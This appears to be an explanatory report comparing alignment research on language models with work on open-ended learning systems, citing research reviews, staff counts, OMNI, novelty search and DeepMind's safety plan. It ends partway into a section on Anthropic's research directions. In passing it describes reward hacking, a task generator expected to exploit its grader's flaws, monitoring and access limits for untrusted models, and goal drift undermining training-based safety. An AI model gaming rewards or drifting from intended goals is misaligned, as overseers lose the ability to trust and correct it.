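# Why alignment research since 2022 has centred on language models rather than open-ended learning systems

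## What open-ended learning is and how it differs from language-model post-training

AI alignment research is technical work to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Since 2022 most of it has studied large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and especially their post-training, the training they receive after learning to predict text. Much less of it concerns open-ended learning, in which a system generates its own tasks, picks its own goals or searches for whatever is new, and keeps learning from the results. Post-training and open-ended learning differ in who decides what the system practises on and what counts as success, and this affects which alignment methods can be applied.

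### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model prompted with a question about the capital of Italy. The model may well continue with another quiz question, because one quiz question usually follows another in its training text. An alignment researcher can change little at this stage except the choice of text.

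Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect demonstrations (instructions paired with good responses) and train the model to imitate the responses. Researchers can change the demonstrations at this stage.

Preference tuning comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the procedure that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes, human annotators rank pairs of the model's outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to score highly on the reward model, while a penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned model it started from. Researchers can change who ranks the outputs, what guidance the annotators follow and how large the penalty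 is. Known failures include reward hacking, also called specification gaming, where the model scores well in a way the designer did not want. Direct preference optimisation, a later method that needs less compute, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs.

Constitutional AI replaces much of the human ranking with written principles. The model critiques and revises its own outputs against them, and developers use the critiques to train it. Researchers then adjust a text that anyone can read and edit, though the model's behaviour depends on how good that text is.

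The last step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks where a program can check the outcome. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) gives the standard form. A problem $x$ comes from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the model (a policy $\pi$ with parameters $\theta$) writes an output $y$, and a verifier returns a reward $r(x,y)$, which typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Training looks for the parameters that make the average reward $J$ as high as possible. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when given $x$, and $N$ is the number of problems in the dataset, that average is

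$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\ \sum_{y}\ \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)$$

For mathematics, the verifier compares answers with a known solution; for code, it runs the program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists as an advantage that this removes the learned reward model, which the language model could game. But software tests are still a proxy for what the programmer wants. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds that a checkable answer does not determine what to reward or how much, since developers may also care about style, consistency or length. For tasks with no single right answer, developers now write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and another language model grades responses against them. The result then depends heavily on the grader.

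The developer chooses the tasks, $\mathcal{D}$, and the standard of success, $r$, in the formula. In the basic form of the method, both stay fixed during training. Something similar holds for demonstrations, rankings and written principles. Much alignment work on language models consists of choosing these things more carefully or inspecting the trained model.

### Systems that find their own tasks

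In open-ended learning, the tasks, the standard of success, or both can change. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes the usual practice in machine learning as directed search, in which the designer writes a formal objective that reflects the desired outcome and optimises towards it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions under which many different things can emerge, some of them perhaps useful.

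Tierra, an artificial world built by the biologist Thomas Ray, is an early example of open-ended learning. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how Ray seeded a simulated computer with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. Mutation varied its descendants, which competed for processor time and memory, and Ray set no goal beyond survival and replication. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs to reproduce, followed by programs immune to the parasites, and then by parasites that got around the immunity.

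Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, noted that Tierra and similar worlds all eventually struggle to keep producing anything new, and proposed rewarding novelty directly. Their evolutionary algorithm, novelty search, scores each candidate by the average distance between its behaviour and that of its nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier novel candidates. The behaviour it rewards therefore changes as the archive grows.

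Novelty search rewarded a simulated robot for finishing where no earlier robot had finished, and used the goal only to decide when to stop. Goal-directed search, which rewarded closeness to the goal, got stuck in maze dead ends that ran close to it. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search with the same settings succeeded in 3 of 40, and selecting robots at random in 4 of 40.

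When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2. Robots could reach endlessly many new places outside the maze without learning anything about the maze itself. An open-ended learner in a large world faces the same problem, so it needs some way to tell which new things are worth pursuing.

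Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, gave that job to a language model. They reasoned that people write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on human text should have picked up the distinction. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The task pool had 15 tasks they counted as interesting, 90 dull variants (collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and so on up to ten) and 1,023 they treated as impossible for the agent.

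OMNI picks the next practice task in two steps. It first measures learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task, and gives more weight to tasks where that rate is rising or falling (a falling rate means the agent is forgetting). It then prompts GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with the tasks the agent already does well and asks which others a human would find interesting to learn next. If GPT-3 labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001.

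| How the algorithm chose practice tasks | Interesting and dull tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress alone | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's labels (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

These are medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned once the agent succeeds at it at least a fifth of the time. The gain from GPT-3's labels is real, but the experiment is a fairly easy test of whether a model can tell interesting tasks from dull ones, because the researchers added the dull tasks deliberately and most people would recognize them immediately. The result still held when they replaced the numerical repeats with synonyms or with combinations of interesting tasks.

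A second experiment, in a simulated kitchen, had no list of tasks to choose from. GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, received the tasks the agent could and could not yet do. It then proposed new ones, such as slicing a potato with a knife, and wrote the code that decided whether the agent had succeeded. In the formula above, the system now supplies both $\mathcal{D}$ and $r$. The developers still wrote the prompt, built the training loop and chose the simulator and the language model, so an alignment researcher who wanted a different outcome would have to change some of these.

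### Novelty and learnability

OMNI's agent is a self-directed learner, meaning that software chooses its tasks and the agent keeps learning from the results. Whether such a system is also open-ended in a strict sense depends on the definition, and for a long time the field had only informal ones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formal definition, which *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adopted to analyse safety. Under this definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as scientific papers, game strategies or snapshots of an agent's abilities, and is open-ended if the sequence is both novel and learnable to a given observer.

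Sheth and colleagues restate both conditions in terms of the observer's prediction error. Write $e(t,s)$ for the expected error when an observer who has seen the artifacts up to time $t$, and nothing after that, predicts the artifact at a later time $s$. Novelty requires that

$$\text{for every } s>t \text{ there is some } u>s \text{ with}\quad e(t,u)>e(t,s)$$

That is, if the observer stops learning at time $t$, then for every future artifact there is a still later one that is harder to predict. Learnability requires that

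$$e(t',s)<e(t,s)\quad\text{whenever } t<t'<s$$

so an observer who has watched for longer predicts any given future artifact better.

A toy system passes both tests. At each step, it tosses a fair coin and prints a whole number that is one higher or one lower than the previous number. The observer's best guess for any future number is the last number seen. If error means squared error, the expected error $e(t,s)$ for step $s$ after watching up to step $t$ is $s-t$. The sequence is novel because the expected error keeps growing for later steps. For an observer who stops watching at step 10, it is 1 for step 11, 10 for step 20 and 100 for step 110. The sequence is also learnable because watching for longer reduces the expected error for a given step. For step 110, it falls from 100 for an observer who stops at step 10 to 50 for one who stops at step 60, and to 1 for one who stops at step 109.

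This walk meets the definition even though nobody would call it creative, which shows how much the definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues accept this. In their account, the observer's choice of error measure determines what counts as interesting, and an observer who tracked only the size of each jump would soon find nothing new in the walk. Their own example is a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows Newton's mechanics finds Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics even more surprising, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict.

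A noisy television is not open-ended because it lacks either novelty or learnability, depending on the kind of noise. If it shows uniform static, the observer gradually learns the distribution, after which no screen is harder to predict than any other, so novelty is missing. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary channels, each with its own unrelated distribution, every switch may surprise the observer. But learnability is missing, because the channels seen so far carry no information about the next one and a longer history therefore does not reduce the observer's prediction error.

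A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept acquiring surprising abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended with a time horizon of about a month. They argue that the same definition excludes the language models of 2024, because a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot keep surprising an observer who can model that dataset. They acknowledge, however, that developers retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own use, and that a model could in principle recombine ideas endlessly using the text in its context. Both complications seem likely to matter more for an agent that works for days and keeps notes than for a chatbot that answers one question.

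### Where the line falls

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) set out the most ambitious plan for open-ended learning. It proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm" instead of inventing the parts of an intelligent machine and assembling them by hand. The algorithm would start simple and learn the network architecture, the learning rule and the training environments for itself, until it produced general AI. Clune's evidence that this is possible is that Darwinian evolution produced the human mind, though it took an enormous amount of computation.

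Between that and an ordinary chatbot lies a range of systems, which Sheth and colleagues treat as a continuum:

- A fixed model. Its developers finish post-training and freeze the weights, and each conversation starts afresh.
- A model with lasting memory. The weights stay frozen, but records of earlier sessions feed into later ones, so behaviour can change with use.
- A self-evolving agent, which changes its own memory, prompts, tools, code or weights as it works. Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, is an early example: a language model sets its curriculum, and the agent stores the skills it has verified in a library for reuse, with no change to any weights.
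- A fully open-ended system, which goes on producing novel and learnable artifacts for as long as anyone watches. Sheth and colleagues say that such systems are not yet in wide deployment.

Most systems in this range use language models. OMNI and Voyager both depend on one, so a paper about language models is not necessarily about fixed systems. How neglected open-ended learning appears depends on which systems count as open-ended. If only fully open-ended systems count, alignment research on them looks very sparse, but there are also few such systems to study. If every agent that rewrites its own memory or tools counts, the gap narrows, because some recent work on language-model agents is then research on open-ended systems.

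Wherever one draws the line between the two kinds of learning, the question is whether alignment researchers were right to concentrate on language models and their post-training. One view is that this focus is a sound bet because language models are the most likely route to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and much of what researchers learn from them will apply to later systems. Another view is that the focus is a blind spot of the kind Ecoffet and colleagues warned about in 2020, because methods that rely on a fixed objective and an unchanging model may fail on a system with neither.

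## How much alignment research studies each kind of system

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series, covers the year to 30 November 2025. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas, which are clusters of papers and people with similar methods or aims. Most entries include an estimate of how many people work on the agenda, in full-time equivalents (FTEs).

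*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* is, as its title says, shallow. The team spent about two hours on each entry and says its members are not specialists in almost any of them. It claims to have processed every alignment paper on the preprint server arXiv. According to the *Methodology* page on the project's website, that means every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, plus everything by about 120 safety researchers. The team also went through all posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and a year of Twitter. A search like this favours people who describe their work as alignment, and would probably miss a robotics group that studies safe exploration but never uses the phrase "AI safety".

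The team used a language model to filter the links before checking them by hand, and some errors got through. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the company's entry gave invented titles for three of its papers, although the links led to real work. The list now has the correct titles. Such errors matter more to someone looking up a paper than to someone counting agendas.

The largest staff estimate by far is for what Arb Research calls iterative alignment, adjusting a base model by optimising its output. Post-training teams at most AI companies do this work, and the review's estimate is more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". These teams also make models more useful and pleasant to talk to, so it is unclear how many of the 500 would say they work on alignment.

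### Sorting the agendas by system

Arb Research sorts agendas mostly by method, for example by whether researchers look inside a model or only at its behaviour. The table below re-sorts all 74 entries in its list that have their own description by the kind of system they concern. The count was made for this report, and Arb Research might well have placed some entries differently.

The sorting rule has three steps:

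1. If the description names a kind of system, the entry goes there.
2. If the description sets out a theory or a design that is supposed to hold for AI in general, the entry goes in the last row.
3. Otherwise, the entry goes with the kind of system that its listed papers and posts mostly study.

| Kind of system | Entries | Sum of staff estimates (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 53 | at least 1,550 |
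| Reinforcement-learning or brain-like agents | 5 | 35–129 |
| Theory or designs tied to no one kind of system | 16 | 55–233 |

Language models account for 72% of the entries. Perhaps ten entries, such as debate (in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge), could reasonably be moved from the first row to the last, but language models would still account for more than half. One could also object that testing a model for dangerous abilities is not alignment research. Without the twelve entries on such evaluations, language models account for 41 of the remaining 62, or about two thirds.

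The imbalance in staff is larger. Adding up the low ends of the estimates gives language models about 95% of the total. Several language-model estimates have no upper limit ("100+"), so the high ends are not comparable. But even using the high ends for the other two groups and the low ends for language models, the share is about 81%. These sums are rough because no estimate covers five of the entries, and the same person can appear under several entries. Double counting is probably worst among the language-model entries, since 13 of them are about the insides of models, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

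The five entries on agents are:

| Entry | What researchers work on | Staff estimate (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| RL safety | Reinforcement-learning agents that game their reward or learn the wrong goal from it | 20–70 |
| Mild optimisation | Agents that settle for a good result instead of the highest possible score | 10–50 |
| Assistance games | Assistants that are uncertain what people want and learn it from them | none given |
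| Human inductive biases | What human learning and deep learning have in common | 4 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | The brain circuits behind human social instincts, as a model for an AI's reward | 1–5 |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Only the first and last of these clearly belong in the group. The other three count only on a generous reading, because their papers mix language models with other systems. Even RL safety is partly about language models, since its eleven listed outputs include one on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and another on undesirable outputs in language models. The five entries together list 32 outputs, fewer than the 44 listed for sparse coding, a single technique for breaking a language model's internal activity into interpretable parts.

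Guaranteed-safe AI, with 10–100 FTEs, is the largest of the 16 entries not tied to any one system. Its researchers want AI systems whose outputs carry a quantitative guarantee of meeting a formal safety specification. Most of the others are tiny. Seven have estimates of 1–10 FTEs, including natural abstractions (a theory of how learners form concepts) and Scientist AI (a proposal for powerful AI that models the world without acting in it). The learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI, has three people. Agent foundations, which tries to make ideas such as agency and optimisation precise, has no estimate.

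None of the 74 entries is about open-ended learning itself, but two come fairly close. Tiling agents is theoretical work on how a system could modify itself while keeping its goals, and Arb Research names one researcher on it, Abram Demski. Supervising AIs improving AIs includes benchmarks for self-modification and tools for tracking how a system's behaviour drifts. Each has an estimated 1–10 FTEs. The table counts the second as language-model work because it concerns models trained partly on the output of earlier models.

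So the table doesn't measure the gap between fixed and open-ended systems exactly. The language-model row includes some work on changing systems. For example, the entry on capability evaluations lists a paper on foundation models (large pretrained models such as GPT-4) exploring their own capabilities, co-written by Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019. Separating out such work would require checking each paper, because the agenda descriptions rarely mention whether the system keeps learning.

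### One researcher's estimate

The figure people are most likely to come across is from Steven Byrnes, who wrote in April 2025 that more than 90% of researchers in AGI safety and alignment focus on language models. In the same post, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he calls his own work "a bit of a lonely pursuit" for that reason. He has worked full-time for years on how to align agents that learn by reinforcement and plan with a model of the world, and he is the only researcher Arb Research names under brain-like AGI safety.

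Byrnes makes this estimate in passing, in a post about something else, and gives no source or method for it. He works in the minority, so he may overestimate the size of the majority. Still, his estimate agrees fairly well with the sums above, which put the language-model share of staff between 81% and 95%. The two are not fully independent, because Byrnes helped Arb Research with its review, but nothing suggests that the staff estimates came from him.

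On the staff estimates, more than half of the remaining 10% is theory and general designs. Most of the rest is about reinforcement-learning agents with a reward that somebody else chose. Byrnes studies an agent with a fixed reward function and a learned idea of what is valuable. Such an agent has some things in common with a self-directed learner but need not generate its own tasks. Probably less than 1% of alignment researchers work on open-ended systems in the strict sense.

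Publication counts cast doubt on Byrnes's further claim that AI researchers outside safety concentrate on language models to the same degree. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracked the topics of papers at machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. In 2025, about 1,296 papers were on language models, the most for any topic in any year, and about 1,202 were on reinforcement learning. The study suggests that much of the recent reinforcement learning may be the kind that developers use to train language models, so the two counts overlap by an unknown amount. But the overlap would have to be very large to produce the ratio in the safety list, where language models have at least twelve times the staff of the agent entries.

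### How the field moved to language models

Ten years ago, alignment research was less focused on language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, used a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody included vases in its reward, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested reinforcement-learning agents in small two-dimensional grids, each posing a different safety problem. Both papers were about agents that act in an environment and learn from reward.

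The field was small in February 2020, when Juric, Sandic and Brcic published *AI safety*, a bibliometric study. They found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015, described most of the technical problems as open, and identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic. The study appeared before language models could have had much influence on the numbers.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) provides the best evidence on what happened next. It sorts AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by year and subfield.

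| Subfield | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share of safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

*Whose Safety?* links the change to the field's move to large language models. Alignment training, safeguards and attempts to make models misbehave all grew as companies deployed chat models. The table supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because its categories describe the type of work rather than the type of system. For example, researchers can also attack and defend image classifiers.

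The sharp fall in agent foundations' share of papers is less reliable than it looks. Shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, according to the study, and 2020 may be one of those years. The 2020 figures of 55.9% and 17.6% match 19 and 6 papers out of 34. If the total was 34, agent foundations went from about six papers to a very small share of a much larger total, and the number of papers on it may have barely changed. In that case, its share would have fallen because newcomers chose other subjects, rather than because researchers abandoned this one.

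Neither this study nor any of the lists gives a precise year for the shift. In machine learning as a whole, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* finds that language models overtook reinforcement learning as a paper topic during 2024. Reinforcement learning still grew every year and had 8.7 times as many papers in 2025 as at the start of the period studied. In alignment, the link to chat models suggests the shift began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so "since 2022" seems about right.

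Arb Research's series can't be used to establish the date, because the counts partly reflect how hard the team searched. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, which it estimates at only about 20% a year.

Some evidence also suggests that lists from the alignment community understate work on other systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the academic literature on AI safety, found that safe reinforcement learning was a prominent theme in titles and abstracts, where words such as "agent", "control" and "explore" stood out. This finding comes from a word cloud, which is weak evidence about shares of research, and the review includes years before the shift to language models. But many academics who work on safe reinforcement learning don't take part in the Alignment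 Forum, and a broader definition of the field would probably raise agents' share of staff above the 2% implied by the low ends of Arb Research's estimates.

### How much open-endedness papers say about safety

Researchers who build open-ended systems may also pay little attention to safety. The paper on OMNI, a system in which GPT-3 or GPT-4 picks interesting tasks for an agent to practise, is one example. Zhang and colleagues begin their introduction by saying that the benefits of more powerful AI depend on solving the "real, significant challenges of AI safety and existential risk", then discuss those benefits. The paper is more than 45 pages long, but safety has its own heading only in the last of 19 appendices, which is one paragraph long.

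Zhang and colleagues write in that paragraph that open-ended algorithms are inherently unpredictable and can therefore produce outcomes that conflict with human values. They suggest using human feedback to update what the model rates as interesting, much as it is used to train chatbots, or using feedback from another AI to reduce the chance that the system selects dangerous tasks. They did not test either method for safety and say more research is needed to find out how well the methods would work.

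The rest of the paper is more relevant to alignment than this suggests. In the discussion, Zhang and colleagues predict that a task generator trained to score well with the model of interestingness would eventually find its flaws, which is specification gaming. They also found a small mismatch in an experiment where some tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these as boring, as they would be for an agent that understood English. The agent didn't, and had to learn each wording separately. It learned 307 tasks with GPT-3's labels, hardly more than the 302 it learned without them. After the researchers explained in the prompt that the agent didn't understand English, it learned 393.

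An alignment researcher might say that the supervisor had a false belief about the system it supervised, and that the correction worked because humans noticed the problem. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a performance problem, which is reasonable in a toy world where the worst outcome is an agent that gathers too little wood. A count based on the word "safety" would leave it out.

OMNI is a single paper from 2023, and it would be unfair to judge a field by it. Many papers on language-model capabilities also have only a paragraph on safety, and Clune and Lehman, who co-wrote OMNI, had already written a paper on safe open-ended AI with Ecoffet in 2020. However, language-model developers have large separate groups who work on the safety of what they build, and Arb Research's list includes no comparable group for open-ended systems.

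### What the counts leave open

The most important omission from these numbers is transfer, meaning how much of the value of research on one kind of system carries over to another. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page counts agendas by the problem they could help to solve. The most common problem, with 29 agendas, is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to depart from what the designer wanted in new situations. By the sorting rule above, 16 of those agendas study language models, 2 study agents and 11 are not tied to any one system.

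Goal misgeneralisation can affect any system that learns from reward, and an open-ended system constantly meets new situations. If the findings of those 16 agendas carry over, the real effort on problems of open-ended learning is many times what the table suggests; otherwise the table is about right. The classification is Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's best guess about what an agenda would achieve if it succeeded, so it reflects what researchers hope for rather than what they have found. But researchers on at least one agenda in the list, high-actuation spaces (an estimated 1–10 FTEs), expect common methods for reading and steering a model's internal activity to fail if later AI runs on a different kind of computing substrate.

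Public lists also leave out private work. Arb Research used only public information and says its list mostly covers problems that one can already write a paper about. This probably leaves out work on both language models and open-ended systems. AI companies don't publish everything they do to align their own language models, and a company experimenting with self-improving systems would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Early theoretical work on open-ended learning also tends to start in private notes. It's hard to say which omission is larger, but it would take a lot of unpublished work on open-ended systems to change the conclusion that alignment research centres on language models.

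The small share of alignment research on open-ended systems is not a mistake in itself. Few fully open-ended systems exist yet, while hundreds of millions of people use language models, so an even split of researchers would be strange. But current use is a poor guide to how much research a future system needs, particularly if that research takes years. Perhaps a few dozen people work on reinforcement-learning and brain-like agents, and a handful on systems that modify themselves, so the field would start with very few researchers if such systems became important quickly.

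## The reasons research groups give for working on language models

Google DeepMind has published a detailed defence of concentrating safety research on the kind of AI that companies already build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company plans to keep AGI from seriously harming humanity. Developers would first try to train a model to pursue the goals they intend, using AI to help people judge its outputs. In case that fails, they would also monitor the model and limit what it can access, as a firm might with an employee it doesn't trust. The plan assumes that today's paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future.

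### DeepMind's forecast

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and improving algorithms to get more from the same computation and data. Their main examples are large language models and deep reinforcement learning with search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. They also include agents that combine language models with tools.

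They think the forecast could fail if progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous or if a new paradigm replaces the current one. They make three claims against each possibility.

| Possible failure | DeepMind's claim | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| A wall | More computation, more data and better algorithms drove past progress | Computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024 |
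| A wall | These inputs can keep growing at recent rates for five years | No clear bottleneck in power, chips, data or processing time |
| A wall | Growth in the inputs will keep making AI more capable | The long record so far |
| A new paradigm | The current paradigm has a head start | Existing data centres, and a workforce with the matching skills |
| A new paradigm | Rivals will attract less investment while progress continues | Rivals are riskier and slower to pay off, and switching would waste existing assets |
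| A new paradigm | No mature rival shows similar promise | Shah and colleagues know of none |

The evidence on bottlenecks comes from a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, who asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, it would increase 10,000-fold in a little over six and a half years. They concluded that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible, with a power supply of one to five gigawatts. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Shah and colleagues think the incentive is large enough to attract that spending, since pay for human labour makes up more than half of the world's economic output.

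Shah and colleagues call the support for the claim that growth will keep producing progress "reasonable", whereas they describe the claim about past progress as strongly supported. They say it would be surprising if such a long trend stopped. They also give an argument against their own view of investment, which is that the rising cost of frontier training gives people more reason to look for something cheaper. They concede that their failure to find a mature rival is not decisive, because history contains many paradigm shifts.

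### Open-ended learners inside the paradigm

This is a fairly good case for the paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it, but their definition is broad enough to include most open-ended learners. The AI-generating algorithm that Clune proposed in 2019 would consist of learning and search on an enormous scale, and DeepMind's own agent AdA learned by deep reinforcement learning. As evidence that computation drives progress, Shah and colleagues cite later versions of AlphaGo that learned only from games they played against themselves.

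The two examples of rival paradigms, systems that make minimal use of learning and emulations of human minds, have little to do with open-ended learning. The current paradigm's head start is also a weak argument against open-ended learning, because a company could train an open-ended learner with the chips, data centres and engineers it already has. So the six claims don't settle whether AGI will come from post-training a language model or from a system that finds its own tasks.

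No purely open-ended system comes close to a language model in breadth, so it is partly right to call open-ended learning an immature rival. But OMNI and Voyager use language models to choose tasks, so they extend the current paradigm more than they compete with it.

DeepMind's plan is narrower than the paradigm it assumes. It concerns foundation models that acquire their capabilities through gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of a network's weights to reduce its error. This excludes purely evolutionary systems such as novelty search. Within that limit, the plan covers some features of self-directed learners and not others:

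- It probably covers an agent that rewrites its own prompts or tools, because Shah and colleagues want their approach to withstand changes in the software around a model.
- It covers goal misgeneralisation. One of the suggested remedies is "online training after deployment", in which the model keeps learning but the developer still supplies the oversight.
- It leaves out systems that change their own weights. Shah and colleagues don't expect this in the foreseeable future and defer the risks to later research.
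- It leaves out goal drift, where a model learns so much while it works that its goals change. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that learning of this kind could change a model's behaviour drastically, "potentially invalidating any training-based safety".

Shah and colleagues defer work on goal drift because the models of the time seemed to learn too little from the text in their context. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. That evidence is now out of date, because in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the Anthropic model of that name had scored 97.5% on the original version. Solving puzzles is very different from acquiring new goals, but Shah and colleagues said researchers should keep monitoring models' ability to learn from context so that they would notice when goal drift became more plausible.

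One of their proposed safety measures also conflicts with open-ended search. They suggest limiting how much a model explores in training, because a model that explores less is less likely to discover ways of gaming its reward, although it also finds fewer creative solutions. Novelty search can't adopt this limit, since exploration is the only thing it rewards.

Shah and colleagues describe what would happen if their forecast proved wrong. If progress stalls, the plan becomes much less relevant, but so do the dangers it addresses. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate", and DeepMind would have to fundamentally rethink its approach. However, a company could build a self-directed learner without a paradigm shift in DeepMind's sense, in which case parts of the plan could stop working while the forecast still looked correct.

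### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a similar priority based on a much weaker forecast. He called AGI "prosaic" if people could build it without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10% and thought prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

Christiano was thinking of reinforcement learning, not language models. He expected prosaic AGI to be a system trained to maximise something easy to measure, such as a company's profit, and worried that nobody knew how to make it pursue what people actually want. A self-directed learner built from known techniques would also count as prosaic AGI. His argument therefore supports work on whatever developers can already build, and favours language models only when combined with a forecast like DeepMind's.

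He also answered the objection that researchers should wait until they know what powerful AI will look like. Take the worst case, in which each possible design needs a completely different alignment method, and let $p$ be the probability of the most likely design. A researcher who bets on that design does useful work with probability $p$. If the researcher knew the design in advance, that probability would rise to 1, so knowing it makes an hour of work more valuable by a factor of at most

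$$\frac{1}{p}$$

If the most likely design has a one in four chance, the factor is at most four. That is a loss, but it doesn't justify waiting until the answer is clear. Some people should still work on less likely designs if the thousandth researcher on the most likely one adds much less than the tenth on another.

Christiano thought that work on prosaic AGI would have some value even if AGI turned out differently, because whatever people built would probably use many of the same techniques and raise many of the same problems. In 2016 he had no experiments to support this claim.

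Some researchers, particularly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody had come close to showing this, since showing it would mean ruling out every possible method. He added that if alignment were infeasible, people should find out early, because AI developers would then have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

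The institute's own agenda for machine learning, Taylor (2016), set a stricter standard. A solution had to work for systems much more capable than those of the day, and it was unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system never discovering a certain fact or strategy. DeepMind explicitly rejects such a requirement. Shah and colleagues want methods that work for the next few steps in capability, and expect to notice later dangers in advance because capabilities rarely jump. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* avoids relying on a forecast by classifying risks according to a property of hypothetical AI that should remain useful "even as AI paradigms might shift". But the proposals in such general agendas are harder to test on existing systems.

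### Short timelines

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that a developer could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. That favours methods that fit into how companies already train models. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time.

Christiano made a related argument. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, because early arrival leaves less time for other people to do the work. If the chance of early arrival is 30%, the early case has a weight of $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ and the late case a weight of $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$, so about 81% of the expected value of today's work lies in the early case. Even a factor of three would put more than half of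 the value there. Early AGI is also more likely to be prosaic, meaning built without fundamentally new ideas, because there is less time for anyone to have one.

A company that may build AGI in a few years has good reason to work on its own models, but that reason is weaker for the field as a whole. Shah and colleagues say that slower research is worth funding, including agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods, but their plan doesn't focus on it. If every group reasons this way, very little slow research will get done.

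Expecting short timelines also doesn't settle which features of near-term systems to study. If developers are going to give language models lasting memory or let them choose their own training tasks before 2030, a group that expects short timelines should be working on those features now.

### Access to real systems and fast feedback

In its 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic asks which research people can do now that developers will find useful later, given that future AI may be very different from today's. Its suggestions include measuring what models can do and how well aligned they are, finding out what a model is "thinking", monitoring it, and supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

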